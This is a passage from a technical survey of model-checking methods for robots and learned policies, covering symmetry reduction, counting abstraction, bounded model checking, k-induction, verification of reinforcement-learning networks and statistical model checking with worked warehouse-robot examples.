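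In their full counterexample, the reduction loses a run in which a statement becomes true, then false, then true again. The flaw does not affect ample sets or checks of whether a bad state is reachable. Its practical impact seems limited, according to Neele and colleagues, because working tools use a stricter test. The simplest version of that test treats two steps as dependent whenever they use the same variable, as muting and the fault both do. Neele and colleagues also found that a 2019 reduction for two-player games could remove a player's only way of avoiding the opponent's goal, an error its authors have since corrected. They recommend checking future proofs by computer.

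### Interchangeable robots

Symmetry reduction treats states that differ only in how the agents are numbered as a single state. Vanlightly (2024), in *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+*, illustrates it with a model of two counters in the specification language TLA+. The model has 9 states. If it doesn't matter which counter is which, "first counter 0, second counter 1" is equivalent to "first counter 1, second counter 0", and 6 states remain.

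A state of three robots is a triple (s₁, s₂, s₃), where sᵢ is the local state of robot i. A permutation renumbers the robots, which rearranges the entries. All the rearrangements of one state form its orbit, which has six members if all three entries differ. The checker keeps one representative of each orbit, such as the one with its entries in sorted order. Loncaric explains in *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems* that TLC does this during the search, converting each state it visits to the canonical state of its orbit.

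For the three delivery robots, this replaces 10⁹ joint states with one state per orbit. The number of orbits is the number of ways to choose three of the 1,000 local states when order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed:

(1,000 × 1,001 × 1,002) / 6 = 167,167,000

Ignoring the identities of n robots reduces the number of states by at most a factor of n!. For ten robots, this reduces 10³⁰ states to about 3 × 10²³, still far too many to list.

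The reduction is exact under two conditions:

- The robots behave identically. If the model has a step from s to t, it also has the corresponding step after any renumbering, and renumbering an initial state gives another initial state.
- The property does not name an individual. Every simple statement in it must keep its truth value when the robots are renumbered. "Two robots share a cell" qualifies, but "robot 1 is at the desk" does not.

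Merging an orbit of identical robots adds no behaviour, unlike most cases of existential abstraction, because if one member can take a step, every member can take the corresponding one. A symmetry-reducing checker therefore explores only the representative's steps. If the robots are not identical, it never explores the steps that only the other members can take.

### What the numbering can hide

Suppose robots 1 and 2 can stop within one cell, but robot 3 has weaker brakes and needs two. Two robots drive along an aisle with one empty cell between them, and the leader stops. Robot 1 can stop in time if it is following robot 3, but robot 3 will hit robot 1 if their positions are swapped. A checker that assumes symmetry treats these situations as equivalent because they differ only in the robots' numbering, so it checks only one. If it checks the one with robot 1 behind, it misses the collision.

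The remedy is to treat only robots 1 and 2 as interchangeable, which leaves 500,500 × 1,000 = 500,500,000 states, about half the original billion. This helps only if the modeller knows about the brakes. Modellers usually describe one robot and copy the description, so the robots may be identical in the model even when one has worn brakes.

A tie-break by identity number causes a similar problem. Two robots reach a crossing at the same time, one from the north and one from the west, and the one with the lower number goes first. If robot 1 is in the north, both get through. If robot 1 is in the west, it blocks the only exit from the northern aisle, and neither robot can move again. A checker that keeps only the first numbering misses this deadlock.

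Some tools exclude such rules by design. In the 1990s Norris Ip and David Dill introduced a data type called a scalarset for identity numbers. A program can test whether two of these values are equal but not which is smaller, so it cannot express this tie-break.

The condition on the property matters most for liveness. Suppose two identical robots share a charger, and the model leaves open which one charges next. The state "robot 1 charges, robot 2 waits" and its reverse belong to the same orbit. If the checker keeps only the first, the reduced model has one state, in which robot 1 is charging, and one transition, from that state back to itself. The property "robot 1 charges again and again" therefore holds in the reduced model, even though in the full model robot 2 may charge every time and robot 1 may never charge.

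The reduction can also cause a false alarm. If the two robots strictly alternate, robot 2 charges again and again, but the reduced model contains no state in which it charges, so the checker reports a violation that cannot happen. Weakening the property to "some robot charges again and again" makes the reduction exact, but the weaker property holds even if one robot never charges while the others do. The reduction is not safe for "every robot charges again and again" either, even though this property treats all robots alike, because the checker has to follow each robot separately through time.

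The built-in documentation of TLA+ warns that using symmetry when checking liveness "can make TLC fail to find errors, or to report nonexistent errors" (quoted by Jay P. in *Temporal prop is violated, but error-trace doesn't show it*). One user reported such a case in the forum post *Problem with the symmetry set option*. With symmetry switched on, TLC announced a violation but displayed a run that did not violate the formula. A manual calls the interaction between symmetry and liveness checking subtle. When a user asked why, Lamport, the creator of TLA+, posted an answer and then deleted it because much of it was wrong (*Symmetry and Liveness*, 2015).

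A sound alternative is to keep robot 1 separate and permute only the others. If the robots are identical, anything the checker proves about robot 1 holds for every robot.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

When robots are interchangeable, a model can use counting abstraction, which records only how many robots are in each local state. Suppose 40 robots can each be driving, waiting or charging. Tracking every robot takes 3⁴⁰ states, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, but there are only 861 ways to divide 40 robots among three modes. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study that applied counting abstraction to a swarm of foraging robots, recording how many were in each state, such as resting or searching. That model ignored the robots' locations, so it could be used to study the swarm's energy but not collisions. Counts also do not show whether the same robot is always the one at the charger.

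A count still assumes a fleet of a particular size, but the designer of a swarm may not know how many robots will take part. Parameterised verification asks whether a property holds for every number of agents, which means checking infinitely many models. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) solve it for some swarms in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*.

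For a property about a single robot, the model keeps one robot in full detail and describes all the others by the set of local states that at least one of them occupies. With the three modes above, there are seven possible sets, however many robots there are. When one of the others stops driving and starts charging, the set doesn't show whether it was the last one driving, so the model allows both outcomes. The model therefore over-approximates every larger swarm, and a property that holds in it holds for all those swarms. If the property fails in the model, the program searches for a cutoff.

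A cutoff is a number c such that the verification result for c robots also holds for every larger number. The program finds one by showing that c robots can reproduce the relevant runs of an abstract model built around c − 1 detailed robots. It must also show that extra robots can always join in steps that all robots take together, since a single robot that could not do so would block the rest. Ordinary checks of systems with up to c robots then give the result for systems of every size.

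Without a proof of a cutoff, checking small fleets can give the wrong answer for larger ones. In a warehouse with 50 parking bays, every robot can park unless the fleet has more than 50 robots. Some systems have no cutoff. If robots pair up permanently to carry shelves, every robot finds a partner exactly when the fleet size is even, however large the fleet is. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their search may therefore never end.

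### Three studies of one swarm rule

Dixon and colleagues checked the alpha algorithm, a swarm rule under which a robot turns round when it has too few neighbours in radio range. They tested whether every robot keeps regaining contact. For two robots, the result depended on the timing model, but for three, the property failed under all four timing models.

In one failing run, two robots drive north together and the third drives south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows them north at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two still have each other as neighbours, so the rule doesn't make them wait. With all robots moving at once, the failure remained when the team doubled the radio range or required two neighbours instead of one. A separate simulation could reproduce the failing runs. Julien Nembrini, who studied the algorithm in his doctoral thesis, already knew of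 this weakness and had designed a successor, the beta algorithm, to overcome it.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, used the symmetry of the floor instead of the symmetry of the robots. Their model fixes one robot in place, facing north, and describes the others relative to it, so shifting or turning the whole swarm does not change the state. For three robots taking strict turns on an 8 by 8 grid, this cut the number of states from 402.7 million to 3.1 million. A check on a 6 by 6 grid took 7 minutes instead of almost 10 hours. The team also re-encoded the model by Dixon and colleagues in this way and got the same verdicts.

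This reduction works only if the floor looks the same from every cell, as it does on a grid that wraps around at the edges. In a warehouse with a charger in one corner, the model would have to record the charger's position relative to the fixed robot, which would bring back the states that the encoding had removed.

Antuña and colleagues also built their own model of the algorithm, with explicit collision avoidance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked a slightly stronger property, that each robot also knows it will keep regaining contact. The table compares the results.

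| Study | Robots | Grid | Movement | Does every robot keep regaining contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 2 | 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 | All at once | Yes |
| Dixon and colleagues | 2 | 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 | Turns or free-running | No |
| Dixon and colleagues | 3 | 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 | All four timings | No |
| Antuña and colleagues, own model | 2 | 5 × 5 | Strict turns | Yes |
| Antuña and colleagues, own model | 3 | 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 | Strict turns | Yes |
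| Antuña and colleagues, own model | 3 | 5 × 5 | Strict turns | No |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio | 2 | 5 × 5 | All at once | Yes |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio | 3 or more | 5 × 5 | All at once | No |

All three studies found the failure with three robots on a 5 by 5 grid, even though they modelled movement differently, so it is unlikely to be a product of one team's simplifications. The favourable results depend much more on the size of the grid. On a 3 by 3 grid that wraps round, every cell borders every other cell, so robots with a radio range of one cell can never lose contact. On a 4 by 4 grid, a robot that drives away can come back into range from the far side. Dixon and colleagues used grids of at least 5 by 5 for this reason. A proof for three robots on a smaller grid is almost no evidence of how they would behave on an open floor.

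The teams also disagreed about timing. Dixon and colleagues considered simultaneous movement the most realistic. Antuña and colleagues left it out because it would let two robots swap cells, the same defect as in the previous section's warehouse grid. The teams reached opposite verdicts for two robots taking strict turns on a 5 by 5 grid. Antuña and colleagues believed their model was closer to the algorithm's intended behaviour, but left open whether one of the models is wrong.

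Kouvaros and Lomuscio obtained the most general result. Their program took about nine minutes to show that three is a cutoff, so the property fails for every swarm of three or more robots. Checking larger swarms directly soon became infeasible, since a swarm of five already had 2.8 × 10³⁴ states and the check for seven ran out of time. Adding robots does not prevent the failure, because in the failing run two robots drive east and one drives west, and any further robot can copy one of the two driving east.

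But copying works only because the model lets any number of robots occupy the same cell. It leaves out collision avoidance, which the method cannot handle, and starts all the robots in one cell. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the neighbour threshold as two, but in the failing run two robots stay in contact with each other while no others are nearby, which fits a threshold of one. The usual experiments with 40 robots had thresholds of 5, 10 or 15. A proof for "every swarm of three or more" on this grid does not cover those settings.

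RoboStar's *alpha algorithm* verifies a model of a single robot following the rule, so it cannot show whether a group stays together. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) combines continuous motion with discrete decisions and computes an over-approximation of where the robots can go. The analysis scaled much better for some models of the swarm than for others that were theoretically equivalent. It proved some properties in tightly controlled setups, but larger ranges of starting positions remained difficult.

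## Checking only the first k steps (from 1999)

Bounded model checking keeps the model as it is but searches for a violation only within the first k steps of each run. By contrast, merging states, skipping redundant orderings and ignoring the identity of robots all make the model smaller without shortening its runs. Bounded model checking is an under-approximation, so finding no violation rules out violations only in those k steps.

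In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Symbolic checkers at the time stored sets of states as compact logical expressions called binary decision diagrams (BDDs). The new method instead used satisfiability solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These solvers could already handle formulas with thousands of variables.

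### One formula for k steps

Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state, T(s, t) that the system can step from s to t, and P(s) that s meets the safety requirement. The verifier makes one copy of the state's variables for each moment from 0 to k and joins the copies into a single formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

The formula describes a run that starts in an initial state, takes k permitted steps and breaks the requirement at some point. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values give each state of a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, no run breaks the requirement within k steps. Writing out the copies this way is called unrolling the system.

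Suppose a warehouse robot starts at battery level 9, loses one level per move and has no charger within reach. The requirement is that the battery never runs flat. With bᵢ for the level after i moves, the formula for k = 8 is:

b₀ = 9 ∧ b₁ = b₀ − 1 ∧ … ∧ b₈ = b₇ − 1 ∧ (b₀ = 0 ∨ … ∨ b₈ = 0)

The first nine conditions force b₈ to be 1, so the formula has no solution and the checker reports no violation. With k = 9, the solver finds b₉ = 0, and the robot is stranded on its ninth move. The result for eight moves does not indicate that the failure is one move away.

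The horizon k counts steps of the model, so how much behaviour it covers also depends on how finely the modeller divides time. If each move takes three steps, the same failure is 27 steps deep, and a horizon of eight covers fewer than three moves.

A liveness violation has to end in a loop, so the formula for liveness also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one. Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit register that should fill with zeros, one bit per step. A faulty version inserts a one at each step instead. With k = 2, the solver finds a run in which all three bits become one and stay one forever.

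The method did well on multipliers, which are hard for BDDs. On a 16-bit design, an improved BDD-based checker exceeded a gigabyte of memory at the ninth output bit, while the fastest satisfiability solver checked all 16 bits in about 18 minutes. The biggest gains came in finding faults. For a circuit that shares a resource among 15 users, Biere and colleagues removed some assumptions that the liveness property needs. Two solvers found the resulting violation in about a second, while the BDD-based checker took 24 minutes. Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda later worked with Clarke to extend the method to software. According to Biere's web page *Bounded Model Checking*, Kroening and Lerda shared the 2018 Computer Aided Verification award with the method's four inventors.

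### How large k has to be

Every finite system has a completeness threshold, the smallest k beyond which a longer search cannot find anything new. If the checker finds no violation up to the threshold, the property holds for runs of every length. In the battery example the threshold is 9, because nine moves take the robot through every level it can reach.

To check a safety property, a search only has to go as far as the most distant reachable state. Biere and colleagues define the diameter of a system as the smallest number d such that whenever one state can be reached from another, it can be reached in at most d steps. On a warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells, a robot that moves between cells sharing an edge can get from any cell to any other in at most 18 moves, so the diameter is 18.

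The diameter is easy to find when a program can list all the states, but then bounded checking is hardly needed. For larger systems, the verifier must show that for every path of d + 1 steps there exists a shorter path to the same state. A satisfiability solver checks whether there exists a run that meets given conditions, but this requirement combines "for every" with "there exists". Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure for such formulas.

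A solver can more easily check the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This is also a safe bound, but it may be much larger than necessary. On the warehouse floor it is 99, because a robot can visit all 100 cells without entering any twice. The number of states is a safe bound too, but using it for three delivery robots would mean unrolling the model a billion times.

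Liveness properties may need still larger bounds. When Biere and colleagues checked the correct version of the resource-sharing circuit, they had no bound on how long a counterexample might be. They could therefore show only that none existed for k = 5 and k = 10.

### k-induction

A method called k-induction can prove a property without the threshold. It consists of two checks:

1. No run violates the property in its first k states.
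2. No sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere in the model, leads directly to an unsafe state.

If both checks pass, the property always holds. A run that violated it would have a first unsafe state. The first check rules out an unsafe state among the first k, so k safe states would come directly before this one. The second check rules out an unsafe state directly after k safe ones, so no such run exists. With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction.

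A robot has a battery level from 0 to 9 and a low-battery light. When the light is off, the robot makes a move and loses one level. When the light is on, it swaps its battery for a full one. At the end of every step, the controller updates the light, switching it on at levels 0 and 1 and off at higher levels. The robot starts at level 9 with the light off. The property to check is that the level never reaches 0.

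With k = 1, the first check succeeds because the initial state is safe. The second check fails because, if the level is 1 and the light is off, the robot moves and the level falls to 0. No actual run contains that state, but the second check allows sequences to start anywhere, so the solver finds it and the result is inconclusive.

With k = 2 both checks succeed. The first succeeds because the first two states have levels 9 and 8, so the battery is not flat in either. The second could fail only if the last safe state before the battery ran flat again had level 1 with the light off. But another step now comes before that state, and the controller would have switched the light on by the end of that step. No such sequence exists, so the battery never runs flat, however long the robot works.

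Raising k does not always help. Suppose the robot can also stand still for a step, leaving the level and the light unchanged. The impossible state can then repeat any number of times before the fatal move, so the second check fails for every k, although the property is still true. One remedy is to require all states in the sequence to be different, which makes k = 2 work again here. Another is to first prove that the light always matches the level, then use this fact in the second check.

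### A database fault 35 steps deep

Some real faults take many steps to appear. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Amazon engineers describe one in the design of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. DynamoDB is a distributed system, but like a robot it has many parts that act in varying order.

The engineer responsible for its fault tolerance had run long stress tests, simulated lost and reordered messages, and written informal proofs. He then described the design in TLA+ and checked it with the model checker TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found that the design could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other processing. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed this fault, and the shortest run showing it had 35 steps.

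TLC found this fault because it searches all the states of a finite model, however many steps away they are. A bounded check of the same model with a horizon of 34 steps would have reported no violation. The fault mattered even though it took a long run to reach, since Amazon's engineers had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in their running systems.

### Unrolling neural policies

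Researchers have also used bounded checking on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Each decision affects what the network observes next, so a check over k decisions needs k copies of the network, with constraints linking each copy to the next. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) explains that the worst-case verification time grows like 2ⁿ for a network of n neurons and like 2ᵏⁿ for k copies of it.

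In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues started with k = 2, where k counts states instead of steps. Even this was enough to find faults in two of the three systems they tested. DeepRM, which schedules jobs on shared computers, violated three of four requirements. For example, it could try to start a job when no processor or memory was free. Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, could fail to pick the highest resolution even when downloads were fast and plenty of video was already stored. In 55 of the counterexamples, it chose the lowest resolution.

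The third system, Custard, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The team checked whether it could get stuck at a single rate well below the capacity of the line, and found no such case. Custard could still alternate endlessly between two low rates, because that loop would be longer than the one checked. The team had retrained Custard with simpler arithmetic that the verifier could handle, so the result applies to the retrained network. Kazak and colleagues caution that some of the systems have hand-written rules that override the network in certain situations.

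Eliyahu and colleagues reached longer horizons with Aurora, a later controller for sending rates. Aurora bases each decision on its last ten observations of the connection and has only 48 neurons in its hidden layer. They too retrained the network with simpler arithmetic. The first requirement was that Aurora should slow down whenever its observations show heavy data loss. Aurora violated this at k = 1 because it sometimes kept its rate unchanged. The second, weaker requirement was that Aurora should eventually slow down if heavy loss persists. The checker found no violation up to k = 8. Queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6 and hours for 7 and 8. At 9 and 10, they exceeded the 24-hour limit.

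Those results did not rule out longer loops or endless runs that never repeat a state exactly, which are possible because Aurora's observations are real numbers. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) covered both cases in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a form of k-induction for liveness. They checked whether Aurora, starting from any state, could make five decisions in a row under heavy loss without slowing down. After about four and a half hours, the verifier proved that Aurora could not. Any endless run without a slowdown would contain five such decisions, so the weaker requirement holds for runs of every length. The proof makes the unfinished queries for 9 and 10 unnecessary.

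Amir and his co-authors also used abstraction to explain DeepRM's faults. They removed the limits on the inputs that describe how busy the computers are, which gives an over-approximation. They proved that, when the queue contains identical jobs, the network always rates starting the second job above waiting. The network had therefore learned to ignore whether any resources were free, so the earlier counterexamples were not rare exceptions.

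### Robots that turn on the spot

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied bounded checks to a small wheeled robot that navigates without a map. The robot's policy receives seven distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. The robot can drive forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. The team trained 780 policies that each succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts, then checked each for six faults.

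Three of the checks were for collisions with an obstacle straight ahead or slightly to one side, and the other three were for endless turning. If the robot turns left and then right, it is back where it started and, because the policy is deterministic, will repeat those turns forever. Twelve turns in the same direction also bring it back to its starting position. A finite check can therefore find a failure that lasts forever. The turning angle matches the spacing of the sensors, so a turn shifts most readings along by one sensor, which makes the link between successive copies of the network easy to write down.

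| Fault | Decisions covered | Usual time per check | Checks | Violations | Unfinished after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into an obstacle although it could turn | 1 | Seconds | 2,340 | 2,126 | 0 |
| Alternates between left and right forever | 2 | Minutes | 780 | 619 | 0 |
| Spins in one direction forever | 12 | A few hours | 1,560 | 293 | About 450 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision check and 778 failed at least one of the six checks. Tests on a real robot confirmed that flagged policies misbehaved. A faster search that follows the network's gradients found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision cases, and it cannot prove that a fault is absent.

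The high failure rates are compatible with the 96% success rate in training, because a single sensor reading that leads to a wrong decision is enough to fail a check, even if the robot seldom meets it. The collision check looks only one decision ahead, but it covers every sensor reading that fits the description, so a policy that passes will not make that mistake at any later step either. The loop checks cover only turning on the spot, so a robot that drives round the same shelf forever would pass them.

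Twelve decisions is a short horizon compared with a 159-second collision trace for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, or with language-model agents that work for hours (both discussed in later sections). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that tools for learned policies still concentrate on single decisions. Some multi-step methods avoid exact copies of the network. For each step, they compute a region that contains every state the system could have reached. This over-approximation gets coarser with every step, so longer horizons make false alarms more likely.

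### Policies with memory

The policies above use only their current inputs to choose each action. A recurrent network also uses a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every decision and carries to the next. To check k decisions, the verifier replaces the recurrent network with k copies of an ordinary network, each passing its memory to the next. This unrolled network gives the same outputs as the original for k decisions, so existing verifiers can check it. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers probabilistic methods for recurrent policies.

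Memory can let small errors build up until they cause a failure beyond the horizon. Suppose a robot's recurrent policy estimates its position by adding up its own movements, and the estimate drifts by one centimetre per decision. If the robot hits a shelf once the error reaches 30 centimetres, a check of 20 decisions finds no collision, although every run of 30 decisions ends in one. Memory also makes the result harder to extend with k-induction, because the second check has to allow any initial memory contents, including ones that no real run would produce. A sequence starting from one of these can make the check fail even when the policy is safe.

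## Estimating safety from sampled runs (from 2002)

Long runs require a lot of computation in a bounded check because every extra decision adds another copy of the policy to the formula. Simulating a run of a thousand decisions takes only a thousand evaluations of the policy. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs, tests each one against the property, and uses statistics to bound the probability of a violation. It doesn't check the runs it doesn't simulate, so the result is an estimate with a margin of error and cannot prove that every run is safe.

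Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed the method in 2002, and Thomas Hérault and colleagues published another version in 2004. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) credits both papers as the originals and gives state explosion as their motive.

### One run at a time

The method needs a model in which chance settles every choice. In the warehouse, for instance, the modeller might let each move lower the battery level with probability 0.3, where the earlier model allowed both outcomes and gave no probabilities. The program then works as follows:

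1. It starts in the initial state and draws each step at random, using the model's probabilities.
2. It stops when the run has gone far enough to decide the property.
3. It records whether the run violated the property.
4. After N runs, it reports the fraction of violations and an interval around it.

The program keeps only the current state in memory, so the total number of states hardly matters.

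Step 2 is easy if the property has a time limit, such as "no collision within 1,000 steps". Without a limit, a run that has not reached its goal may still do so. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin. The probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 if the coin can land heads at all and 0 if it can't, and no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. A simulator can safely stop such a run only after detecting that the run has entered a part of the model with no goal and no exit. In general, detecting this requires storing the states visited, which loses the saving in memory. Budde and colleagues therefore assume that a run which can no longer succeed ends in a single state that repeats forever, as is true of most published models.

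### How many runs

Let p be the true probability of a violation and p̂ the fraction of violations in N independent runs. Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). The same bound applies to falling short by ε, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for N gives:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

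For a margin of ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error (δ = 0.05), ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln 40 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so the program needs 18,445 runs. If 369 of them end in a collision, the estimated collision probability is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 3%. This means that if many teams repeated the whole experiment, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

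The size of the model does not appear in the formula, so a model of three robots needs as many runs as a model of thirty. Raising the confidence adds relatively few runs. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles the number, to 38,005. Narrowing the margin adds far more because ε is squared, and ε = 0.001 takes about 1.84 million runs with δ at 5%.

Okamoto's bound also requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. It contains every value of p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, and the probability of a count at least as low, are both at least δ/2. Budde and colleagues calculate that this method needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin and confidence.

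### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Engineers often want to know only whether the failure probability is below some limit, which can take far fewer runs. Suppose the limit is 2%, and a wrong answer is acceptable if the true value lies between 1% and 3%. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well 3% and 1% explain the runs so far. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

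- A collision is three times as likely under 3% as under 1%, so the program multiplies the ratio by 3.
- A safe run is slightly less likely under 3%, so the program multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.99.

The program stops with the answer "above the limit" when the ratio reaches 20, and "below the limit" when it falls to 1/20. With these thresholds, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5% if the true probability is at most 1% or at least 3%. If there are no collisions, the test ends after 147 runs. Each collision adds about 54 runs, but the test ends after three runs if all three have collisions.

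### When no run fails

Safety engineers hope to see no failures at all, but a clean record supports only a modest claim. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N

A failure probability above 3/N would have produced at least one failure in N runs with a probability above 95%. A thousand safe runs therefore bound the failure probability at 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million safe runs. (A two-sided 95% interval gives an upper limit of 3.7/N.) If one of the runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N. The same arithmetic applies to simulations of aircraft collision avoidance, described in a later section.

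A collision rate of one in a million trips can still be too high. At that rate, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would have a collision every ten days on average. Measuring such a rate is even harder than bounding it, because an estimate within 10% of the true value takes about 384 million runs.

A small sample can also be seriously misleading when a rare outcome has large consequences. Budde and colleagues built a model whose average outcome depends on a very large value that occurs once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include the rare outcome at all. According to an abstract from SEAMS (2020), a symposium on self-adaptive software, statistical analysis may similarly underestimate the effect of improbable inputs that make a neural network misbehave.

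### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling is one of two techniques that reduce the number of runs by steering the simulation towards failures. It changes the model's probabilities and then corrects the estimate for the change. If a brake fault occurs in one run in 1,000, the simulator can insert it in half of the runs and count each run with the fault as 1/500 of a run. This requires knowing the original probabilities and which events to make more frequent. The estimate may miss collisions that have another cause if the new probabilities make that cause rarer.

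Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and divides the path to a failure into levels. For two robots, the levels might be gaps of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 metres, and then contact. The program starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first level. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and saves those that reach the second level. It repeats this up to the last level. The fractions of runs that reached each of the six levels are then multiplied together to estimate the probability of contact.

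If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, the collision probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The 6,000 partial runs estimate this probability with a typical error of about 23% if the states saved at each level are about equally dangerous. Direct simulation would need more than 18 million runs to match that accuracy.

The simulator must be able to save a run partway through and restart it from there, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. The levels must also reflect what makes a collision likely. Suppose heavy traffic causes some collisions and sudden brake failure, which happens in one run in 100,000, causes the rest. The program ranks runs only by the gap between robots, so it keeps restarting from ordinary heavy traffic. Its 6,000 runs will probably include no brake failures, so the estimate will leave out the collisions they cause. Splitting therefore works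 best for failures whose causes the engineers already understand.

### Choices without probabilities

In the models discussed so far, every choice is random. Models of robots usually also contain nondeterminism, for example about when a person steps into an aisle, and a simulator must resolve each such choice. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tools implicitly choose uniformly at random.

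Suppose a robot passes ten crossings, and at each one a person either waits or steps out and delays it. The robot reaches a junction late enough to hit another robot only if all ten people step out. If each person's choice is simulated uniformly at random, the crash happens in one run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on average. If a scheduler (a rule that settles every nondeterministic choice) always sends the person out, the crash is certain. Both figures are compatible with the model because it gives no probabilities for the people's behaviour.

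With ten choices, a test of 1,000 runs has a 38% chance of showing no crash. With twenty choices, uniform simulation produces a crash about once in a million runs, and 1,000 runs will almost certainly show none. More runs make the estimate more precise, but it still assumes that people at every crossing are equally likely to choose either option.

The worst scheduler may be too pessimistic for ten strangers who act independently, but realistic if the ten choices come from copies of the same program, which could all do the same thing every time. An engineer who has measured how often people step out can put those probabilities into the model. Otherwise, the safe approach is to look for the highest failure probability that any scheduler can cause.

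### Sampling schedulers

A scheduler can be written as a table with an entry for every state that offers a choice, but the table may be too large to store. Lightweight scheduler sampling replaces the table with a single number, typically 32 bits long. When the simulation reaches a state with k choices, the program hashes the scheduler's number together with the state to get another number, and the remainder after dividing that by k determines the choice. Each scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in a given state, and different numbers give unrelated schedulers. The program simulates runs under many schedulers and keeps the one with the most failures.

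At the ten crossings, a randomly drawn scheduler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending out all ten people, so sampling schedulers finds the dangerous combination no sooner than uniform simulation does. But once the program draws that scheduler, every run under it crashes, and the engineers see a failure probability of 1 instead of the 0.1% that uniform simulation showed.

Testing more schedulers makes it more likely that some estimates are wrong. If a program tests 1,000 schedulers with a 5% chance of error each, about 50 of the confidence intervals may be wrong, and the scheduler that looks worst may look that way only by chance. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among all the schedulers. They also re-evaluate the most promising ones with fresh runs, so that the chance results that led to a scheduler's selection do not affect its final estimate.

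A more basic limit is that sampling may miss the worst scheduler. A model with 100 independent yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ schedulers, and a 32-bit number can identify at most 2³² of them. The result is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, note that sampling comes close to the optimum only if good schedulers are common.

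D'Argenio and colleagues extended the technique to several goals at once, such as getting the most use from a satellite without draining its battery. Here each scheduler is a way of controlling the system, and the technique is used to find the best available trade-offs. It gives each sampled scheduler a confidence interval for every goal. The pessimistic ends of these intervals show what is achievable, at the stated confidence, but the optimistic ends don't set a limit on what is possible, because a better scheduler may have gone unsampled. A designer may therefore miss an improvement, and a verifier who uses sampling to look for the worst environment may miss a crash.

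They tested three versions on 40 problems, with fewer than 10,000 schedulers in each experiment. One problem with about 2.7 billion states took 3 to 11 seconds, while exhaustive tools exceeded their one-hour limit. On a small treasure-hunting problem, the results were off from the true optimum by a factor of 1.02 to 1.34 at the worst point. On a problem about carrying breakable bottles, with 40.6 million states, they were off by a factor of 43 to 117. Different random seeds also gave clearly different results. Trying many schedulers with 30 runs each usually worked better than trying fewer with 1,000 runs each, which suggests that finding a good scheduler was harder than measuring it.

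### Estimating every step instead

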